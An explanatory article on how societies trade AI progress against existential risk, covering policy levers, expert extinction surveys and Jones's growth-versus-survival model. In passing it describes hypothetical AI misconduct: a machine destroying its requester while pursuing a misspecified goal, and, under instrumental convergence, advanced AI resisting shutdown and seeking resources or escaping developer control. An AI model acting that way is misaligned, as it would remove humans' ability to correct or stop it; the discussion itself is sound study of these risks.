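# How societies choose between AI progress and safety from existential risk

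## What societies are choosing when they set the pace of AI

The pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is the rate at which developers replace their most capable systems with more capable ones. A few companies lead this work. Some of the people who run them say that advanced AI could cure most major diseases and speed up economic growth, but could also end in disaster for civilisation. Societies that host, fund or use the technology have to decide how fast to go, what developers must show before they proceed, whether some systems should not be built, and who may build the rest. Societies that pass no law are still making a choice, because they leave the companies to set the pace.

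### Four terms

The idea of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers cases where people survive but can never regain what they lost. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an Oxford research group, acknowledged that the phrase is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes clearer, though that term leaves out these cases.

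A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could recover. The possibility of recovery separates it from an existential risk, so the death toll alone does not determine which kind a risk is. Bostrom classed a conventional world war as recoverable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, but he added that this makes neither of them acceptable. *California SB 53* (2025), a law in the AGORA database, sets a much lower bar. It counts as catastrophic a foreseeable risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

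A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. California needed a measurable definition, so its law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later modifications. That threshold stays fixed as the most capable models improve, and the law has a state department recommend updates to it every year.

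Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary enough that two bans on it could forbid very different things. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) use the term for general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, limits the comparison to virtually all economically relevant domains. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, sets a lower bar. According to a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a system qualifies if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The best models of late 2026 arguably meet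 that description already, though few people would say that they greatly exceed human minds in general.

### Ambition and survival

Even cautious accounts of AI's benefits describe large gains. California's legislators listed advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider a more extreme scenario, in which cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, growth rates rise perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and ageing no longer limits lifespans. They assume this scenario as a starting point and do not argue that it is likely.

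National power is a separate reason to pursue AI. President Donald Trump regards the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A government can hold that view and care little about longer lives or faster science. Because it fears coming second, its generals may see great harm in a delay that doctors would consider minor.

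Societies weigh these against existential safety. The risks Amodei names are loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Loss of control is the least familiar of these. In an early illustration by Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to do so, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its makers gave it the wrong goal and it has the power to pursue it, not out of malice.

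### Four levers

A society can adjust at least four things about AI development: its speed, the conditions for going ahead, a ceiling on capability, and who may build. People often reduce these options to a choice between building and stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the danger is not fixed but depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Amodei sells AI, and his belief that good choices can make the risk very small is disputed. But the risk depends on those choices even if they can't make it very small.

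The most obvious choice is speed, but the stated length of a rule is a poor guide to the delay it causes. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that such a rule would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In the same forecasting model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians, and Lifland reports high uncertainty around the waiting-period figures. The effects probably differ because the waiting period slows the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, while postponing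 one run lets that loop continue.

Slowing down reduces danger only if safety research turns the extra time into protection. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of each month in which a model of a given strength is running from the danger of each step to a stronger one. He compares them to the risk of each day spent high on a mountain and the risk of each stretch climbed. If a company spreads the same steps over more months, the danger of the steps stays the same and the monthly danger accumulates for longer. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research turns time into protection. In Gan's scenario, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the danger about every three months, but he fitted that rate to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the true rate is much slower, the same cut in danger takes years.

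A government can instead attach conditions to going ahead. California requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish how they identify and address dangerous capabilities, and to release summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release the model. These provisions do not require a regulator's approval, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval before any company deployed an advanced system. A condition can also be a limit on danger. The AI Futures Project's example, which Gan analyses, is a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, judged by outside assessors, who would first need a credible way to measure that risk.

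A limit on AI capability rules out some systems no matter how carefully a company would build them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Such a limit is hard to apply because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore recommends setting limits well below the level suspected to be dangerous. It recommends restricting both computing power and research on better algorithms, since gains in one can make up for a limit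 on the other. Limits this conservative would also forbid systems that would have turned out harmless and useful.

Finally, governments can influence who builds AI, mainly by controlling the specialised chips it requires. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and strengthening protection against model theft. He wants the export controls to preserve a lead. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead use export controls to stop anyone abroad from building superintelligence, which Americans would also be barred from building.

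A single rule can both slow AI progress and redirect effort. The AI Futures Project has suggested minimum shares of computing power for particular uses. In its example, at least 70 percent goes to serving customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats direction as a separate policy choice, in which governments could favour safety work or treatments for neglected diseases whatever they decide about speed.

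Pause, pacing and ban are settings of these levers. A pause temporarily halts training or release. The Associated Press reported that Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, wants to halt all frontier development so that Congress can write good laws. Pacing deliberately slows capability growth while development continues, as Amodei's waiting period would. A ban is a prohibition with no set end, such as the Sanders-Casar bill's permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

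These distinctions divide people who agree that progress is too fast. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a negotiated international slowdown. He wants the pause to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

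### Who holds the levers in December 2026

Company heads decide most directly when to train and release a model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that two American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Investors fund the speed and expect a return. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible share sale and that its competitor xAI has raised $20 billion to expand. National governments could overrule both groups but so far rely heavily on consent. In the United States, developers share models with the government before release through a voluntary process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The September accord between Trump and six technology executives is also voluntary, and Congress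 has no consensus on what a binding federal law should contain. Any slowdown across the leading powers needs the agreement of Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, whom Alberto calls the two key holders.

### Why this differs from an ordinary safety decision

Societies usually learn safety from accidents. When a bridge falls, engineers find the fault and avoid it in later bridges. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method fails for existential risks, because nobody would be in a position to learn from the first failure. Precautions against these risks, and the sacrifices they require, have to come before the evidence that would normally justify them.

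Governments may also lose the ability to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this could happen through the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models. It adds that officials might not recognise the point of no return when they reach it. This weakens the natural compromise of carrying on now and stopping if things look bad. But slowing down early can waste the delay on problems that nobody can yet study. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time.

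AI also imposes risks on people who have not consented to them. Someone who boards a plane accepts a risk in exchange for a journey, but an extinction caused by AI would kill even people who had never used it. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies proceed without "broad public consent", and a forum post, *The perpetual technological cage*, objects that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but only some would share the benefits. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Bostrom made the matching point that lower existential risk benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, so markets tend to supply too little protection. Slowing AI raises the same problem, since patients waiting for a cure did not agree to the delay.

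Nobody can calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe from past frequencies. Insurers price car accidents from millions of cases, but humans have never gone extinct, so people have to rely on informed judgement. Bostrom counts the first atomic test, in 1945, as an existential risk because there was some concern beforehand that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but he includes it because people must act on what they know at the time. Such estimates are hard to check and can differ widely. Amodei has given a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", while the AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control if development runs at full speed. The two figures describe different events under different assumptions.

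Delay has victims too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would bring forward many such cures, each year of waiting means the deaths of people who could have been saved, and they are as real as the people a catastrophe would kill. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since people will also die if superintelligence is not built, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

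Bostrom reaches this result from a person-affecting view, which considers only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Everyone now alive will die of something, so the comparison to a patient is fair. The comparison is much weaker on an impersonal view, which also considers the lives of possible future people, because humanity as a whole has no fatal illness and could wait decades for a safer operation. Even a reader who accepts the person-affecting view needs to know how likely the operation is to kill and how much healthy life it would add.

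## What is known about the gains and the dangers

Economists' forecasts for advanced AI range from a small rise in productivity to growth that keeps accelerating. AI researchers' estimates of the chance that it leads to existential catastrophe range from about zero to near certainty. Nobody can yet settle either question by measurement, but much of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions that readers can examine.

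### How much AI could add to growth

Economists who study automation usually divide work into tasks and ask which of them a machine could do more cheaply. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews this research and cites Daron Acemoglu for some of the more modest near-term estimates. To see how an estimate can be small, suppose AI affects tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy's costs and makes them 15 percent cheaper. Total costs then fall by 0.75 percent, a one-time gain spread over the years companies take to adopt the technology. Acemoglu also warns that lower costs do not necessarily improve welfare, since a company can save money in ways that leave its workers or customers worse off.

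Models of explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly all tasks, including research. Today a richer economy cannot quickly produce more researchers, because people take decades to raise and train. If machines did the research, an economy could spend its extra output on more machines, which would find better techniques and raise output again, with each round speeding up the next.

Whether this loop takes off depends on bottlenecks, the steps that stay slow when other steps speed up. If a drug takes ten years to develop, five for analysis and five for clinical trials, an AI that did the analysis instantly would halve the time. Further improvements in AI would help only if they shortened the trials. Ruan describes a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which AI's effect on growth depends on how easily machines can substitute for whatever remains scarce. Ruan also covers 2026 work by Davidson,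 which found that the conditions for explosive growth are hard to meet even when AI automates AI research.

So Acemoglu and the modellers of explosive growth could agree about today's AI and still disagree about how many tasks it will reach and how much the remaining tasks will hold back the rest. AI researchers have not settled this either. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2016. Its answers date from December 2024 and its results from September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.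 AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and phrasing may explain some of the gap.

### What researchers have measured so far

Most measurements cover small pieces of the economy. Ruan's review includes studies in which generative AI improved performance in professional writing and customer support, with the largest gains among weaker or less experienced workers. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that in the first years of chatbot use, workers adopted the tools quickly while their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed. All these studies predate the models of late 2026.

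Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain such gaps by what they call the productivity J-curve. Companies first have to invest in reorganising their work around a new technology, and the gains appear in the statistics only later. This explanation is plausible, but it makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because for several years they would look much the same whether or not a boom was coming.

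AI has made striking progress in some sciences. Scientists already use it to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts to show its AI's progress in mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the release alongside mathematicians' fears for their profession.

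However, mathematics may be a poor guide to medicine, because mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, also in Ruan's review, conclude that better prediction can speed up discovery but scientists still need the capacity to run experiments. Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases within five to ten years therefore depends on how much AI can shorten experiments and trials, as well as on how capable it becomes.

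### Asking researchers about extinction

AI Impacts also asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, which is close to the definition of existential risk. Portfolio reports a median answer of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 percent, which is higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less, and another quarter answered 25 percent or more.

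AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the authors removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. The authors also think the sample has too few people from frontier companies, which publish less at those venues than they used to. The answers are two years old as of December 2026.

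Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of the 2023 survey's question about extinction itself promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. The survey's lead author, Katja Grace, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that different versions of the question drew similar answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the three wordings used in 2023. One asks about AI advances in general, another asks about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third sets a limit of 100 years. Depending on the version, 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

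That difference is modest compared with the differences between individual researchers. But every version mentions extinction, so the similar answers don't show what researchers would have raised unprompted. Portfolio describes a separate study that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents considered deepfakes a substantial or extreme concern.

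### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026 on the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts it at 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

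These figures are not interchangeable with the AI Impacts ones because they cover different outcomes. An AI-caused war that killed a billion people would meet the Institute's definition, but not AI Impacts' if humanity could recover. AI Impacts would also count a permanent loss of control that killed no one, which the Institute would not. An earlier Institute tournament asked about extinction from AI this century, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the result as about 3 percent.

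Some much higher estimates are for far less severe events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds, and saw their peers' reasoning between rounds. They judged that 18 of the risks each have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Fraud could therefore approach the study's $100 billion threshold without threatening civilisation.

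### What insiders believe

Some of the highest estimates come from people who have worked at the frontier companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade". Press reports soon cut that period by more than half. The L.A. Times quoted him correctly but wrote "this decade" in its summary, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave the deadline as 2030.

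*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects estimates from two other insiders: Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Their estimates are far higher than Hubinger's, but the conditions differ. Irving gave no date, and Williams assumed that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
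|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
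| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Amodei's one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly" does not fit in the table because the phrase does not specify an outcome. Some insiders avoid numbers. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

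Insiders are worth listening to because they may see models and test results before the public does, but that does not make them good forecasters of extinction, and those who speak publicly are an unusual group. The Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, covers interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of the big AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

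### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51 percent agreed that such drives will emerge.

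Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent sceptics, argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation, which explains much of how an expert can put the risk near zero. The usual reply is an idea called instrumental convergence. A machine with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and has more resources, so it may resist control without any desire to survive. LeCun's argument answers the fear that machines will inherit human instincts, but it doesn't answer this one. Whether real systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly depends on how developers train them, and neither side can settle that by argument alone.

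In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name, and the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Field suggests that unfamiliarity helps explain their lack of concern. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry have more reason to read about the research. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship.

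Experts also disagree about timing. In Field's survey, 42 percent thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. That reason not to worry has weakened. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. In its latest survey, that year was 2042.

Others disagree about how people will react. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies, which would leave no time to learn from smaller disasters. Differences between experts made up only about half of the total variation across all the questions that Murphy and colleagues put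 to their panel. Each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest, so much would remain uncertain even if the experts fully agreed.

### What these estimates can support

Shendruk objects that the extinction percentages are not based on data and lend false authority to a wild claim. She is right that nobody has calculated them from past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that 10 percent within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but concedes that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The same objection applies equally to a confident estimate of zero.

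The surveys show that concern extends beyond a few campaigners and disaffected employees. Three-quarters of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1 percent or more. That may be enough for some decisions. A reader who commented on Hanania's article argued that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to cut the risk drastically. But these surveys can't justify a policy that makes sense at 5 percent and not at 15 percent, because even the median and mean of the same answers differ by nearly a factor of two.

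Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some forecasters who give low estimates of the risk probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If a government decided not to regulate because of those estimates, it would remove one of the reasons they were low. A forecast is useful for choosing a policy only if the forecaster specifies which policy it assumes, as Williams did.

An estimate of risk also does not determine how fast someone wants AI development to go. About half of AI Impacts' respondents put the danger at 10 percent or more, but when asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent of respondents chose a faster pace and 34 percent a slower one. In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving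 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

### Why gains and dangers rise together

The economist Charles Jones, who has modelled the choice between growth and survival, points out that the AI that could transform growth is also the most likely to be dangerous. Software that only drafts letters will neither end disease nor escape its developer's control. A system that can do a virologist's work might design vaccines or pathogens. The L.A. Times reports that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses.

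The Forecasting Research Institute's figures fit this pattern. In its median expert forecasts, the danger by 2100 is five times as high after rapid progress as after slow progress, and cybercrime losses in 2031 are about 52 percent higher. In explaining their forecasts, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the figures compare two possible worlds, so they do not show how much danger a particular policy would add by speeding up AI. Two equally capable systems can also differ in how freely they act and how well their developers have secured them.

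Many AI researchers see some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from AI. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

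It is therefore a mistake to estimate the average gain and the average danger separately and then compare them. If slow and rapid progress are equally likely, the Institute's figures give an average 6 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. But nearly all of the extraordinary growth would come with rapid progress, where the chance is 10 percent, so anyone who wants that growth has to accept the higher risk. The same mistake can exaggerate the case for restraint, if someone who expects AI to remain weak enough to add only a little to productivity weighs that small gain against the dangers of superintelligence.

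## How economic models trade growth against survival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), uses a simple model in which the same AI brings both economic growth and a risk of extinction. Depending on the assumptions, the best choice ranges from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never switching the AI on. Jones does not claim to know which answer is right, because nobody can measure some of the inputs, but the model helps show which assumptions change the answer.

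### When to stop

Jones imagines a single planner who decides for everyone and wants to maximize people's expected wellbeing. The planner can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so T years multiply it by e^(gT). Each year also carries a risk δ of extinction, so humanity survives the whole period with probability e^(−δT). With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, ten years of AI would multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90 percent chance of survival. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once, and that survivors then consume a constant amount, c, forever.

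The planner also needs a utility function, u(c), which gives the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero, so expected wellbeing is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c).

Now suppose the planner considers one more year of AI. With probability δ everyone loses u(c), so the expected loss is δ × u(c). The year also raises consumption by g × c. Each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger and stop at the level of consumption, c*, where the two are equal:

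δ × u(c*) = g × c* × u′(c*)

Dividing both sides by δ × c* × u′(c*) gives Jones's stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. The planner runs the AI until v reaches the ratio of growth to risk.

Population size and the planner's discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally. In this first model, a planner who cares about the next million years stops on the same day as one who cares about the next fifty. Speed cancels out too, because an AI that brought half the growth at half the risk would take the planner to the same final consumption and total risk over twice as many years. The rule determines how far to go with AI, and a slower pace is better only if it cuts the risk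 by a larger proportion than it cuts growth.

### What a year of life is worth

Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. He derives this from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The figure does not measure what any particular person's life is worth, and none of them has agreed to die for $10 million.

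American government agencies value a life at about $10 million or more when they judge safety rules. Jones applies the $10 million figure to a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. He takes consumption per person to be about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

### Two kinds of planner

The stopping rule also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call curvature and write as γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of their next dollar, and utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

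With γ = 2 and today's American consumption set to 1, the utility function that fits v = 6 is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Its marginal utility is 1/c², so v(c) = 7c − 1. If annual growth is 10 percent and the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent, g/δ is 10. The planner therefore stops when 7c − 1 = 10, at c = 11/7, or 57 percent above today's consumption. Reaching that level takes about 4.5 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about 4 percent.

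With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c. v(c) reaches 10 only when log c is 4, when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk over that time is 33 percent.

| Curvature | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

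The table assumes a risk of 1 percent a year. If the risk is 2 percent, with growth still at 10 percent, the ratio g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. Curvature affects when to stop, but the decision to start depends only on whether g/δ is above 6, which at 10 percent growth means an annual risk below about 1.7 percent.

Jones says that his two values for the risk are "completely made up", and 10 percent growth is five times the United States average over the past 150 years. The 6 is also uncertain. In a later paper, he puts American consumption at $56,000 per person and keeps the value of a statistical life at $10 million, so the same division gives about 4.5. A planner facing a 2 percent risk would then run the AI for a while after all. Valuing a statistical life at more than $11.2 million would reverse the decision again.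 No government could safely base a decision to stop AI on a calculation whose result depends on which consumption figure it uses.

The difference between log utility and γ = 2 is far larger, and the true value of γ may lie between the two. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger harsimony says, without giving a source, that people's measured γ is around 1.5. In Jones's formula, that value gives about eight years of AI, consumption of 2.25 times today's and a total risk of 8 percent.

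### Infinite wealth and longer lives

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. If utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, a person today has a utility of 6, a person ten times richer has 6.9, and a person with infinite consumption has 7. Some theorists expect AI to bring a singularity, in which growth accelerates until consumption becomes effectively infinite. Under this formula, even that would raise a person's utility by only a sixth.

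Jones examines this case in a second model, in which the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year. The model gives the highest one-time risk worth taking.

The singularity case can be checked by hand. Discounting and mortality together make each future year count 2 percent less than the year before. With this weighting, utility averages 7 after a singularity and 6.5 without AI, because ordinary growth covers half the distance to utility's upper limit. The planner accepts the gamble if the chance of survival times 7 is more than 6.5, which means the risk of extinction must be below 1 in 14, or about 7 percent.

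| Curvature | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason to prefer the lower rows. But Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, reports an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise the ceiling those rows assume. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics. If AI invents goods that nobody can buy today, a ceiling based on today's choices underestimates how much AI could add to utility.

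In the right-hand columns, Jones halves the mortality rate to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. This changes the cut-off far more than infinite wealth does, raising it from 4.9 to 29 percent for γ = 2. Jones writes that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year.

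The researchers' estimates in the AI Impacts survey, a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent, fall between these cut-offs. A planner with γ = 2 would refuse either risk for growth alone but accept either one for growth and doubled lifespans. So whether AI is worth the risk depends much more on medicine than on GDP.

That conclusion holds only if the dangerous AI is the only source of the longer lives. If safer, specialised medical systems would cut mortality to 0.75 percent anyway, putting that figure into Jones's formula for the world without advanced AI lowers the 29 percent cut-off to about 18 percent. A better alternative lowers the risk worth accepting from the more powerful system. Jones also assumes that mortality halves as soon as the planner adopts AI, although clinical trials and building hospitals would take years.

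### Counting people who do not exist yet

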